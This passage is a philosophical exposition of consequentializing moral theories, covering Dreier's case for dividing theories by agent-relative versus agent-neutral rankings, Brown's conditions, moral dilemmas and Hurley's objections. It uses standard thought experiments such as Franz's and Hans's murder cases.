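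Other familiar uses of "good for" do not capture the idea either. Cullity distinguishes three: something can benefit a person, serve the person's purposes, or be good in the person's opinion. He imagines that his daughter gets a job while a depressive illness leaves him unmoved by the news. Her success is not good in his opinion, but it is still something for him in particular to celebrate, and his failure to respond is part of what is wrong with him. An agent's ranking is therefore meant to record how that agent ought to rank outcomes, whatever the agent's interests or opinions. Philosophers dispute whether "good relative to an agent" has any clear meaning beyond this.

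### Murdering now to avoid murdering later

Franz sometimes ought to murder even on his own ranking, because the problem that the shared ranking faced in Mafia can also arise within a single life. Suppose he knows on Monday that he will murder two people on Friday unless he murders someone today. Hammerton gives a similar example in which homicidal urges are gradually overcoming a man called Raskolnikov, and a single killing now would prevent several later, perhaps because the police would lock him up. All the murders in Franz's case are his own, so murdering today scores 10 for badness and refusing scores 20, and he ought to murder. Giving his own murders a heavier weight does not help, since any weight *w* yields *w* against 2*w*. Lexical priority does not help either, because one murder of his own is fewer than two.

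Some philosophers accept this result because they think the constraint gives Franz the aim of not killing, and if he will kill whatever he does, he does best to kill as few people as he can. Others, including Frances Kamm, think that he must still refuse. Since preventing another person's murders cannot justify killing an innocent, they see no reason why preventing one's own should. Hammerton adds on their behalf that an exception for one's own future murders seems to put the agent's clean hands ahead of the victim's rights. Robert Nozick's "side-constraints" also support refusal, because they limit what people may do in pursuit of any end. *Consequentializing Constraints* explains that this includes the end of minimising one's own acts of the forbidden type. The case for refusing seems the stronger one if the constraint exists to protect victims, since the person Franz would kill on Monday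 has the same complaint whether the later murderer would be Franz or Hans.

To reproduce this stricter constraint, a consequentialist has to index rankings to times as well as to agents. Schroeder credits the proposal to Louise (2004), in *Relativity of Value and the Consequentialist Umbrella*, and to Michael Smith. Suppose that, relative to Franz at a given time, a murder that he commits at that time counts 10, and every other murder counts 1, including those he commits at other times. His choice on Monday then looks like this:

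| Ranking | Murder once on Monday | Refuse on Monday, murder twice on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Franz's, at all times | 10 | 20 |
| Franz's on Monday | 10 | 2 |
| Franz's on Friday | 1 | 20 |

If Franz follows his Monday ranking, he refuses to murder that day. By Friday, he will rank the outcome in which he murdered on Monday above the one in which he murders twice. But that gives him no excuse, because on Friday he ought to murder nobody, which scores 0. The constraint is now time-relative as well as agent-relative. Each day, it gives Franz the aim of not murdering that day.

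A rule can be relative to time without being relative to the agent. Hammerton borrows Broome's example of a rule to spend everything available on rescuing miners who are trapped now, even if this leaves too little to rescue a larger number later. The rule is agent-neutral because everyone has the same aim at any given time, but that aim changes as time passes.

Not every constraint needs the index to times in every case, either. Hammerton thinks an agent may break one promise to a person to keep several comparable promises to that person later, but that it is perhaps wrong to do so for the sake of promises to other people. To match these verdicts, a ranking could give later breaches full weight only when they wrong the same person as today's breach would. Suppose that breaking one promise today is the only way to keep three next week. If all the promises are to one friend, breaking today's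 scores 10 for badness and keeping it scores 30, so the agent may break it. If next week's promises are to three other people, keeping today's scores only 3, so keeping it ranks higher.

### The general recipe

Adjusting weights case by case is laborious and unnecessary. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) gives a general recipe, which is to treat whatever considerations a theory counts as relevant to whether an act is right or wrong as relevant to the ranking of outcomes instead. In a 2011 book, he describes a mechanical way of doing this, which he calls the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot. For each choice an agent faces, one identifies the acts the theory permits and ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. An agent who brings about a top-ranked outcome then always does something the theory permits.

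In Franz's case the procedure ranks the outcome of refusing above the outcome of murdering, without using any numbers. If the theory contains a threshold, the order reverses once enough murders are at stake. If the theory forbids him to murder on Monday even to avoid murdering on Friday, his ranking on Monday places the outcome of murdering that day below the outcome of murdering on Friday. The procedure relies on the broad sense of "outcome", which includes the act itself, so whatever made an act wrong can lower its outcome in the ranking.

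The original theory need not resemble consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to the view that acts are right when they accord with God's will, and that God wills people to keep the Ten Commandments. The matching ranking places an outcome in which the agent keeps the commandments above one in which the agent breaks any of them. Lying is wrong on both theories, but on the new one it is wrong because of where its outcome ranks. Philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be recast this way.

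Nozick described this possibility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), eight years before Sen's article. He imagined someone who, in setting his goals, distinguishes his own violations of rights from other people's and gives his own infinite negative weight. No number of violations by others could then outweigh one of his own. Nozick called such ways of turning a constraint into a goal gimmicky.

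The complaint is fair against the Footian Procedure, which derives the ranking from the verdicts and so cannot provide a reason for accepting them. It has less force against someone who can defend the ranking independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one such defence, which starts from the idea that people are especially responsible for what they themselves do. Abe should blame himself more for breaking his own promise than for letting Bert and Carl break theirs, and that gives him a reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps his. A defender of the ranking can offer this reason to someone who has not yet decided what Abe ought to do.

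The recipe does not itself make rankings agent-relative. Applied to classical utilitarianism, it can give everyone the same one.

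## Dreier's argument for redrawing the division

The recipe for consequentializing yields either one ranking that everyone shares or a different ranking for each agent, depending on the theory it starts from. In *Structures of normative theories*, Dreier (1993) argued that philosophers should focus on this difference rather than on whether a theory is consequentialist. He used "agent-centered" to mean "agent-relative".

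### The argument of 1993

Dreier had his own version of the recipe fourteen years before Portmore published his, and Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes it. Starting from that recipe, the argument for redrawing the division runs roughly as follows:

1. One can write every plausible moral theory as a ranking of outcomes plus an instruction to bring about the top-ranked one.
2. A feature that all plausible theories share cannot separate them from one another.
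3. So having a ranking to maximise does not separate plausible theories from one another.
4. Some plausible theories give every agent the same ranking, while others give different agents different rankings.
5. So the division between agent-neutral and agent-relative theories is more basic than the division between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

Some philosophers reject step 1. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, denies that anyone can rewrite Kantian or Aristotelian ethics in this way. But even if step 1 is true, step 5 does not follow from steps 3 and 4 alone. Two theories that both have the form of a ranking might still disagree about something deeper than whether people share the ranking, such as *why* killing is wrong. Dreier's main attempt to fill this gap in the argument came in 2011.

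In 1993 he also drew the bolder conclusion that every moral view is consequentialist and that people who accept common-sense morality aim to maximise the good as much as anyone. The new classification doesn't depend on this conclusion, because someone could deny that Franz's and Hans's rankings measure goodness and still agree that the rankings differ.

### Objections aimed at the wrong target

Dreier thought that confusing the two contrasts leads to logical errors, especially in arguments against theories that philosophers take to be non-consequentialist. One common complaint is that such theories ignore the good. Applied to Mafia, where you can prevent two killings by killing a third person, the complaint amounts to this argument:

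- You ought always to bring about the best outcome you can.
- In Mafia, the best outcome you can bring about is the one in which you kill.
- So in Mafia you ought to kill.

The argument depends on what "best" means. If it means "ranked highest for you", a defender of the constraint can accept the first premise but will reject the second, because refusing ranks higher for you. If it means "impersonally best", she may accept the second premise but will deny the first. The argument looks convincing only if "best" changes meaning between the premises.

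Dreier replied that the charge of ignoring the good is false. S. Andrew Schroeder (not the Mark Schroeder of the Franz example) quotes him in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017). Dreier wrote that common-sense moralists do pursue the good, but they may understand it in an agent-centered way, while their usual challengers understand it in an agent-neutral way. The challengers might still be right, but they need a separate argument that everyone ought to have the same ranking. Pointing out that it is good to maximise the good does not supply that argument.

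Another familiar objection is that a constraint makes people too concerned with keeping their own hands clean. As Dougherty puts it, it is hard to believe that a wish to avoid dirty hands could be so important that more people should die for it. Critics usually direct this objection at deontology, but Dougherty points out that it would not apply to a deontologist who held that everyone, including bystanders, should oppose your killing the third stranger, because your own opposition would then have nothing special to do with you. If such a view is possible, the objection is to agent-relativity rather than to deontology.

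Opponents of consequentialism can make the same mistake in reverse. Brown describes a typical exchange in which someone objects that a judge could avert a riot by convicting an innocent man. The consequentialist replies that a better theory of the good would count the violation of the man's rights as part of the outcome. Mafia is a harder case, because both options involve violations, but a consequentialist who allows agent-relative rankings can handle it too. On Dreier's wide understanding of consequentialism, Mafia can refute at most the view that everyone should share the familiar kind of ranking, on which two killings are worse than one.

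### How the remaining dispute might be settled

If both sides tell people to maximise something, they need some other way to decide whether everyone should maximise the same thing. Dreier thought the best hope was metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and what could make them true. He examined ideal observer theory, contractualism and virtue theory as examples.

Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, describes ideal observer theory as the view that the correct moral factors are those that a suitably described observer would endorse, for instance one with full information and an impartial, benevolent concern for everyone. This could favour agent-neutrality, because an impartial observer who ranked outcomes would have no reason to mind a murder by Franz more than one by Hans. But the same observer, asked which rules people should live by, might well endorse "look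 after your own children", since children tend to do better that way. A critic can also object that defining the observer as impartial and benevolent already assumes much of utilitarianism.

Contractualists hold, roughly, that moral principles are those people could agree to live by. People who know their own circumstances might agree that each should refrain from killing and look after his own family, because each wants protection from the others and has a family to care for. They might agree on different principles if they did not know who they would turn out to be. In Mafia, someone with an equal chance of being any of the three strangers has a two-in-three chance of dying if you refuse to kill and a one-in-three chance if you kill, so that person has a reason to prefer a principle that minimises killings.

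Virtue theorists start from what a good person would do or care about. This seems to help the agent-relative side, because a good parent cares about her own children in a way she does not care about other people's, and a loyal friend is loyal to *his* friends. But benevolence seems to help the agent-neutral side, and a virtue theorist has to say what a person with both traits does when the traits conflict.

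So none of the three approaches settles the matter without further assumptions about the observer, the contracting parties or the virtues. But they let the two sides argue about more than their conflicting intuitions about Mafia.

### The argument of 2011

In "In Defense of Consequentializing" (2011), Dreier gave a stronger argument from two claims. The first, the Extensional Equivalence Thesis, is that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about whether each act is required, permitted or forbidden. The second, which he called the Extensionality Thesis, is that only these verdicts matter in a moral view. Together they imply that a non-consequentialist theory and its counterpart are notational variants, meaning the same theory in different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to "100 degrees Celsius" and "212 degrees Fahrenheit",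 which name the same temperature.

Dreier illustrated the idea with John Rawls's view that equality helps make an act right without making its outcome good. Another philosopher might say instead that equality makes outcomes good and thereby helps make acts right. If the two give equality the same weight and reach the same verdicts in every case, Dreier thinks they will soon realise that they disagree only about notation, that is, about whether to call equality "good-making" or "right-making". In his view, what matters is which features of an outcome, including the act itself, affect whether the act is right. He calls these features the "active ingredients".

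Dreier's argument assumes that "good outcome" has no meaning of its own. If it had one, the two philosophers would have something to disagree about. Dreier defends the assumption by drawing on Philippa Foot, who had suggested that the notion of a good state of affairs comes from certain moral theories and not from ordinary thought. In Dreier's version, whatever everyday notion we have of a good outcome has too little content to be distinguished from the notion of what we are to choose. S. Andrew Schroeder observes that Dreier offers little further support for this claim, which Dreier himself calls a "suspicion" and a "hunch". Many philosophers also reject the claim that only verdicts matter, because they think moral theories are supposed to explain *why* acts are right.

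The argument does not show that consequentialism has won. Dreier accepted that one can also turn every plausible theory into a form of deontology. He preferred to write theories as rankings for the practical reason that this makes important structural differences, such as agent-centeredness, easier to see.

If Dreier is right about notation, there is a better reason than convenience for treating agent-relativity as basic. The difference between agent-neutral and agent-relative theories remains when the theories are reworded. "Do not murder" gives Franz and Hans different aims whether it is written as a rule or as a pair of rankings. Whether a theory counts as consequentialist, by contrast, would change with the wording, just as the number on a thermometer changes with the scale while the temperature stays the same. This contrast would close the gap before step 5. If Dreier is wrong about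 notation, the older division may still mark a real difference in how theories explain their verdicts, and he would need another reason for calling it less basic.

### Dreier's Conjecture

Mark Schroeder discusses "Dreier's Conjecture", the claim that agent-relative consequentialism is so compelling that charity requires us to suppose that everyone already believes it. He counts Smith and Louise among those who accept the conjecture, but not Portmore.

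Schroeder objects that a theory isn't compelling just because it uses the word "good". He imagines Agent-Relative Orangeology, which tells everyone to maximize what is "orange-relative-to" them. If "good-relative-to" is only a technical term for whatever ranking gives the right verdicts, then a theory that uses it is the same as Orangeology, and nobody would think that charity requires attributing Orangeology to everyone. So defenders of the conjecture need to explain how an agent's ranking relates to goodness as people ordinarily understand it.

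If a deontological theory and its consequentialist counterpart are notational variants, the counterpart can't be more compelling than the original. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that consequentializing improves a theory. S. Andrew Schroeder argues that Dreier is not committed to that view, and notes that in 2011 Dreier rejected Mark Schroeder's description of his argument. Dreier's new classification is even safer from the problem. Franz's "orange" ranking would differ from Hans's in exactly the way that their other rankings do.

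### What Louise and Smith add

Louise reaches a similar view by considering a rival division, on which consequentialists *promote* a value such as honesty, bringing about as much of it as possible, while non-consequentialists *honour* it, exemplifying it in their own acts even if less of it results. Someone who honours honesty will not tell one lie to prevent five other people from lying. But a person who ranks her own lie below any number of lies by others will also refuse, and she will be promoting what ranks highest for her. Louise considers the objection that every theory turns out to be consequentialist in this way. If so, the distinction between honouring and promoting collapses into the one between relative and neutral value. She concludes that the question is now whether to be a "value-neutralist" or a "value-relativist", rather than whether to be a consequentialist.

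Louise and Smith also index rankings to times, which complicates Dreier's division. Classifying theories only by whether people share a ranking groups Broad's rule about rescuing the miners who are trapped now with utilitarianism, even though everyone's aim under the rule changes as time passes. It also groups ordinary egoism, on which each person should care about his whole life, with constraints that are relative to times as well as to agents.

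Smith explains what the rankings mean. In "Neutral and Relative Value after Moore" (2003), he argued that it would not be absurd for goodness to be relative to a person, so happiness could have relative value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that what is best relative to someone is what that person has most reason to desire. Dreier made a similar suggestion in 2011, writing that it seems fitting for me to prefer my children's safety to your children's, and for you to prefer the reverse. Such an account gives an agent's ranking some content apart from the verdicts it produces, which is what Mark Schroeder asked for. It is less clear that the account fits constraints as well as it fits parental love, since many people who refuse to kill in Mafia may still wish that fewer people would die.

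In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith writes that the basic metaphysical features of the world favour a deontological theory that "has been consequentialized", and cites his 2009 article "Two Kinds of Consequentialism". He presumably does not think, then, that deontology and consequentialism exclude each other.

### Egoism and Kant on the same side

Dreier's division sorts the standard examples as follows:

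| Theory or rule | Franz's ultimate aim | Hans's ultimate aim | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | The most happiness overall | The most happiness overall | Neutral |
| Egoism | Franz's life goes as well as possible | Hans's life goes as well as possible | Relative |
| Duty to one's children | Franz cares for his children | Hans cares for his children | Relative |
| Constraint against murder | Franz does not murder | Hans does not murder | Relative |

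This puts egoists on the same side as Immanuel Kant, who thought it wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. Philosophers have more often grouped egoists with utilitarians, because both tell people to produce as much of some good as they can. Mark Schroeder thinks egoism and utilitarianism share something deep that makes both appealing, and he credits Henry Sidgwick with showing this.

The new grouping would be a discovery if agent-relative theories shared strengths or weaknesses, and to some extent they do. *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) proposes a test that a moral theory fails if, in some possible case, everyone would have more reason to prefer the world where they all act wrongly to the world where they all act rightly. Egoism fails this test. Suppose that each of two egoists can either take £100 for himself or give the other £200. According to egoism, each ought to take the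 £100, but both would be richer if both gave the £200.

A constraint with a threshold can fail in the same way. Suppose that on each man's ranking his own killing counts 10 for badness, while a killing by anyone else or a death by drowning counts 1. Franz can save nine people from a flood only by killing someone, and Hans is in the same position with nine other people. Each must refuse, because nine is less than ten:

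| What they do | Badness on Franz's ranking | Badness on Hans's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse, as they should | 18 | 18 |
| Both kill, which is wrong | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1 + 10 = 11 |

Each man therefore ranks the outcome in which both act wrongly above the one in which both act rightly. A utilitarian who counts all deaths alike would tell both men to kill, so that two people die instead of eighteen, and would have no reason to wish they had disobeyed. Egoism and the constraint seem to have nothing in common here except that the two agents have different rankings.

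This example does not work against Kant himself, however. If the constraint is absolute, no number of drownings could make up for Franz's own killing, so he would still prefer that both men refuse. The objection applies to egoists and moderate deontologists, but not to the strictest deontologists.

The grouping is also of little use in predicting how people will act. In the case where a murderer will kill Azra and another person unless Azra kills a third, the egoist and the utilitarian both tell her to kill, the egoist because she will survive and the utilitarian because fewer people will die. Only the deontologist tells her to refuse. *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints* makes a similar point with Jones, who concludes that it is rational to pursue only his own happiness. Jones is a convinced agent-relativist and for that reason accepts no limits on how he treats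 others. In *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, Bennett questions even a narrower grouping, Scheffler's use of "agent-centered" for both permissions to favour one's own concerns and restrictions such as the one against killing.

Rule-consequentialism raises a further problem for Dreier's 2011 view. On Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone internalised it. These rules give people different aims, such as caring for their own families, and do not let anyone break a rule to get others to keep it. But the justification for the rules is wholly impersonal. In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling therefore call the theory's agent-relativity derivative, and reserve the name "deontology" for theories on which some agent-relative considerations matter in their own right. Dreier's view leaves no room for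 this distinction. If only verdicts matter, rule-consequentialism counts as agent-relative, like Kant's theory, however impersonal its justification.

The grouping seems to be a real discovery about the structure of theories but a poor guide to what they value. Under an agent-relative theory, people's rankings differ, but they may differ over each person's own welfare, own children or own acts. For anyone deciding whether to accept the theory, which of these it concerns matters at least as much as whether it is agent-relative.

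### Disputes about the word "consequentialism"

Jacobson predicted in 2008 that Dreier's wide use of "consequentialism" would remain idiosyncratic. In 2020, however, Hammerton described the wide use as the dominant practice, though he noted that Scheffler, Pettit and Brown restrict the word to theories with a neutral ranking. Hammerton thinks the choice between the two uses matters little, as long as everyone can see which theories are possible.

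McNaughton and Rawling resist for a more principled reason. In *Value and Agent-Relative Reasons*, they say it is central to all "universalist" consequentialist theories that the value of a state of affairs does not depend on the agent's point of view. Such theories are therefore agent-neutral about both the right and the good. Zong (2000), in *Agent Neutrality Is the Exclusive Feature of Consequentialism*, goes further and denies that there can be agent-relative consequentialist theories or agent-neutral non-consequentialist ones. If Zong is right, the old and new divisions coincide.

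Much of this dispute is about words, as Brown's definition shows. He writes R<sub>*i*</sub>(*A*) for the outcomes in a set *A* that a theory permits an agent *i* to choose. A theory counts as consequentialist only if R<sub>*i*</sub>(*A*) = R<sub>*j*</sub>(*A*) for every set of outcomes and every pair of agents *i* and *j*. Let *A* contain two outcomes, one in which only Franz murders and one in which only Hans does. The constraint permits each man to choose only the outcome in which the other murders, so the theory fails the test. Brown does not call it consequentialist, while Dreier would call it agent-relative consequentialism, but they agree about what sets it apart from utilitarianism. Their more substantial disagreement is about theories that pass this test but, according to Brown, still do not fit any ranking.

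## Whether every moral theory can be written as a ranking of outcomes

Dreier's first premise is that every plausible moral theory can be written as a ranking of outcomes. To test such claims, Brown worked out which patterns of verdicts a ranking can produce.

### Brown's three conditions

Brown treats outcomes as whole possible worlds, and R<sub>*i*</sub>(*A*) is again the part of a set *A*, here finite, that a theory permits agent *i* to choose. His rankings are complete, meaning that of any two outcomes at least one ranks as high as the other. They are also transitive, so if *x* ranks at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, then *x* ranks at least as high as *z*. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one such ranking on which, in every choice, the permitted outcomes are those that rank at least as high as every alternative. Brown proves that a theory meets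 this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

- *Agent Neutrality*: R<sub>*i*</sub>(*A*) = R<sub>*j*</sub>(*A*) for any two agents, which constraints violate.
- *No Moral Dilemmas*: R<sub>*i*</sub>(*A*) is never empty, so there is always something the agent may do.
- *Dominance*: if *x* is permitted and *y* forbidden in one choice, then *y* is not permitted in any other choice where *x* is available.

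Dominance is the least intuitive condition. Brown illustrates it with a "satisficing" utilitarian, who does not insist on the best outcome and permits any that contains at least 80% as much wellbeing as the best one available:

| Outcome | Wellbeing | When the third option is *w*<sub>3</sub> | When the third option is *w*<sub>4</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*<sub>1</sub> | 100 | permitted | permitted |
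| *w*<sub>2</sub> | 80 | forbidden (less than 96) | permitted (exactly 80% of 100) |
| *w*<sub>3</sub> | 120 | permitted | not available |
| *w*<sub>4</sub> | 60 | not available | forbidden |

A ranking would have to place *w*<sub>1</sub> above *w*<sub>2</sub> to match the first set of verdicts, but rank the two equally to match the second.

Ted Sider's self-other utilitarianism, which lets people sacrifice themselves for smaller benefits to others, also violates Dominance. It permits an act that maximises either everyone's total wellbeing or the total for everyone except the agent. Suppose the agent and one other person can get (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0), with the agent's share first. The agent may choose (0, 1), which is as good as possible for the other person, but not (1, 0). But if (1, 1) is unavailable, the agent may choose either of the other two, because their totals are equal.

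These results damage Dreier's position less than they seem to, because Brown requires more than Dreier needs. Brown's proof constructs a ranking from one agent's permissions and uses Agent Neutrality only to extend it to everyone else. So a theory that meets the other two conditions still gives each agent a complete ranking of their own. Brown considers combining these rankings into a single order of world-and-person pairs, but objects that many such orders would fit the same verdicts. What Franz and Hans ought to do does not settle whether one outcome ranks higher for Franz than another ranks for Hans. But Dreier's classification does not require such comparisons.

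The failures of Dominance also disappear if we allow incomplete rankings and permit an act whenever no available alternative outranks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines act-consequentialism in this way and counts self-other utilitarianism as an example. For the satisficer, one outcome outranks another only if the second contains less than 80% of the first's wellbeing, so 120 outranks 80 but 100 does not. Brown grants that all his examples against Dominance fit incomplete rankings. He objects that they fit more than one such ranking, because the verdicts do not show whether two outcomes are equally good or incomparable. This is a reason to doubt that the ranking picks out a single thing called "the good", but the theory can still be written as a ranking.

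### When everything is forbidden

Theories that allow moral dilemmas, in which a person cannot avoid acting wrongly, are harder to write as a ranking of outcomes. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* tests the premise with an example from Peter Vallentyne. David has promised to phone his wife at exactly five o'clock and, forgetting this, has promised to phone a friend at the same moment. He can phone his wife (A), phone his friend (B) or phone neither (C). If it is always wrong to break a promise, all three options are forbidden.

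No complete and transitive ranking can yield this verdict. Suppose we compare A with B and keep whichever ranks at least as high as the other, then do the same with that option and C. By transitivity, the remaining option ranks at least as high as both of the others, so the instruction to bring about a top-ranked outcome permits it. If all three tie, the instruction permits all of them.

An incomplete ranking does not help if an act is permitted whenever nothing outranks it, because a finite set of options without a cycle always has at least one that nothing outranks. One could instead permit only acts that rank at least as high as every alternative, which would forbid options that cannot be compared. Brown argues that an option can be among the best without meeting this requirement. Suppose he promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral.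 You could complain if Stonehenge were more impressive, but not if neither were more impressive than the other. Dreier similarly found it hard to see why neither of two acts ought to be done if neither is better than the other.

Peterson (2008), in *The Asymmetry Argument*, points out that a cyclic ranking would also produce a dilemma. If A outranks B, B outranks C, and C outranks A, then whatever David does, he could have done something that ranks higher, so all three acts are wrong. Brown excludes such cycles by definition, because he requires rankings to be transitive, and he offers no separate argument against them.

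This solution has other problems. A cyclical ranking has no top outcome, so it gives David nothing to aim at. A cycle also needs at least three options, and if David had to phone one person or the other, A would have to outrank B and B would have to outrank A. In the original case, C breaks both promises, so it is hard to see why anyone would rank it above A except to get the desired verdict.

Suikkanen finds a similar problem with five other ways of building dilemmas into consequentialism. All five work formally, but their simple versions produce dilemmas in the wrong cases. Suppose that keeping promises and preventing harm are incomparable, and that incomparable options are all forbidden. If you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and an evil demon will inflict twenty years of excruciating pain on her if you go, you face a dilemma, though it seems obvious that you should stay away.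 Or suppose that an act is permitted only if its outcome is at least 15% better than the next best. Then you may not buy any of several equally good chocolate bars. Another method counts impossible acts among a person's options. David then acts wrongly whatever he does, because phoning both people at once would be better, but nearly everyone else also acts wrongly nearly all the time. One could adjust each method to produce dilemmas only where people intuitively see them, but Suikkanen thinks little could justify the adjustments except those same intuitions.

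### Whether "plausible" carries the argument

Dreier replied that theories with dilemmas are implausible, so the premise does not cover them. Suikkanen reports that Dreier thought moral concepts would lose their connection with action if everything a person can do could be forbidden. This reason does not involve rankings. If Dreier had called these theories implausible just because they did not fit a ranking, the premise would be true by definition.

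But not everyone accepts Dreier's reason, since some philosophers believe in moral dilemmas. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible but regards their possibility as a substantive question. So the premise rests partly on a moral claim that some of the theories being classified deny. This is awkward because a classification should cover false theories too.

Dreier's reason also fails to cover every exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a theory on which A is morally better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Here is one way this could happen. Suppose that one act is better than another if it does better on at least two of three considerations:

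| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A | B | C |
| Loyalty | B | C | A |
| Kindness | C | A | B |

Suppose act A beats B on honesty and kindness, B beats C on honesty and loyalty, and C beats A on loyalty and kindness. If the theory requires the act that wins on two of these three values whenever only two acts are available, no transitive ranking can match it, whether complete or incomplete. If the theory also permits any of the three acts when all are available, a cyclic ranking can't match it either, because such a ranking would forbid all three. The theory always permits at least one act, so Dreier's complaint about dilemmas does not apply to it. He would need a separate argument that moral comparisons have to be transitive.

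### Hurley on acting for the right reasons

Hurley thinks the exceptions include Aristotelian and Kantian ethics, two of the most familiar moral theories. In an example he borrows from Parfit, a gangster pays for his coffee but would stop if he learned that the security camera was broken. The gangster does what a just person would do, but on an Aristotelian view he does not act justly, because that requires choosing the act for its own sake and from a settled character. Similarly, Kant's shopkeeper who is honest only out of self-interest acts in accordance with duty, but on Hurley's reading he does not act as duty requires. Hurley compares these cases to that of someone who believes a truth for bad reasons and so does not know it. He insists that the Aristotelian and Kantian verdicts are about the acts themselves, not just the agent's character.

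If a ranking ignores motives, the gangster's payment is acceptable, and the ranking can't capture the verdict that he fails to act justly. Placing paying out of justice above paying out of fear can recover that verdict, but Hurley argues that the ranking then simply restates the Aristotelian theory. Whenever someone acts justly, it trivially comes about that someone has acted justly. A substantive consequentialist must also claim that the value of this outcome gives people their reason to act. Aristotelians and Kantians deny this, because they think that many reasons to respect a person or stand by a friend are not reasons to bring anything about.

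This objection is serious for anyone who hopes to turn Kantian ethics into a new and better theory. It is much less serious for Dreier, who held in 2011 that the two versions would be the same theory in different words. His view requires only that both versions give the same verdicts, and outcomes, in the usual broad sense, already include the agent's motives.

Hurley may concede too much when he allows that a ranking of motives secures matching verdicts. A ranking can only select among available outcomes, and the gangster may be unable to make himself pay out of justice this morning. If so, the highest-ranked outcome open to him is one in which he pays for bad reasons, and by doing so he satisfies the instruction to bring about the top-ranked outcome. But the Aristotelian still says that he fails to act justly. If that counts as a verdict that he acts wrongly, his position is much like David's,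 since everything he can do is deficient in some way. Dreier could reply that the failure is in the gangster's character, but only by rejecting Hurley's account of what the verdict is about.

### The triviality worry

Brown raises the opposite worry, that consequentializing might succeed too easily. If every theory counted as consequentialist, the claim that an act is right if it maximises the good would mean only that an act is right if it is right. He is pleased to find theories that cannot be consequentialized, because they show that consequentialism has some content.

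How much content the claim that every moral theory can be written as a ranking of outcomes has depends on how finely outcomes may be described. In the broad sense, an outcome presumably includes what else the agent could have done, so settling for 80 units of wellbeing when 120 were available is a different outcome from settling for 80 when the most available was 100. On this fine description, an agent at a given time never meets the same outcome in two different choices. For any theory, one can then score each outcome, for each agent and time, as 1 if the theory permits the act that leads to it and 0 if it does not. Telling the agent to bring about a top-scoring outcome gives the same verdicts as the theory, however arbitrary the theory is. This method also handles the cyclic comparisons of honesty, loyalty and kindness, because choosing A when B is the only alternative is now a different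 outcome from choosing A when C is available.

Dilemmas, in which every option is forbidden, still do not fit. Every outcome scores 0, so they all tie for first place and the instruction permits them all. When outcomes are described this finely, the premise implies only one thing about morality, which is that there is always something a person may do.

Peterson accepts that consequentialism has virtually no practical implications of its own, and thinks its value lies in clarifying how to do ethics. Describing outcomes more finely can also erase Dreier's division between agent-relative and agent-neutral theories, although the result might seem to help him, since a feature that all theories share cannot separate them. Cullity noted that Franz, Hans and Jens can share a ranking if a murder committed to prevent two others counts as more than twice as bad as an ordinary one. Brown acknowledges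 that Agent Neutrality would exclude nothing if different agents never had the same outcomes to choose from. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* also argues, against Brown, that agent-neutral consequentialists can accept constraints.

Egoism is harder to turn into an agent-neutral theory. Suppose that Franz and Hans each put down a coin at the same moment. Franz wins a pound from Hans if the coins match, and Hans wins a pound from Franz if they differ. Write Franz's coin first, so that HT means that Franz shows heads and Hans tails. If both egoists had to share a ranking, it would need to satisfy four conditions:

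- HT above HH, because Hans ought to show tails when Franz shows heads.
- TT above HT, because Franz ought to show tails when Hans does.
- TH above TT, because Hans ought to show heads when Franz shows tails.
- HH above TH, because Franz ought to show heads when Hans does.

These form a circle. Adding detail to the descriptions does not help, because the two players produce each outcome together and so cannot have separate versions of it.

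To keep constraints agent-relative, Dreier therefore has to limit which differences between outcomes can affect their ranking. He suggests that an agent's ranking reflects what it is fitting for that agent to prefer, which could provide a limit. It would then be an open question whether Jens ought to mind a murder by Franz more than the two murders it prevents. But the same limit makes it harder to defend the premise that every moral theory can be written as a ranking, because a defender would have to show that people could reasonably have the preferences each theory requires.

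### How much of the premise Dreier needs

Dreier's 2011 argument works only if every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart, because a theory without one could not be a notational variant of a consequentialist theory. His 1993 division depends on a much weaker claim. If ordinary constraints can be written as rankings of outcomes, as Franz's can, then having a ranking does not separate utilitarians from people who accept constraints.

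Theories that fit no ranking can still be agent-neutral or agent-relative, since the test for rules does not involve rankings. For example, two absolute rules each forbid everything David can do. The rule that each person must keep his own promises is agent-relative, while the rule that everyone must ensure that nobody breaks a promise is agent-neutral.

These exceptions do not restore the old division between consequentialists and deontologists either. Suikkanen describes a view on which an act is permitted only if the value of its outcome exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose letting go of a button will break Timothy's arm, while holding it down will kill five billion people. The view considers only how good the outcomes are, yet it forbids both acts if both outcomes fall below the threshold. No ranking with a top member can match that verdict, though a ranking can match a moderate constraint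 against killing.

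## Whether theories with the same verdicts can still be different theories

Dreier held in 2011 that when a theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts, the two are one theory in different words. The usual objection is that people can agree about what Abe should do and still disagree about why. A deontologist and an agent-relative consequentialist both forbid Abe to break his promise, even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Both can also accept that the outcome in which he breaks it ranks low for him. But the deontologist thinks the outcome ranks low because breaking the promise is wrong, whereas the consequentialist thinks breaking the promise is wrong because the outcome ranks low.

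### The order of explanation

This objection is older than the word "consequentialism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds precursors in E. F. Carritt (1928) and W. D. Ross (1939), who both argued that if we think broken promises are bad, it should be only because breaking a promise is wrong.

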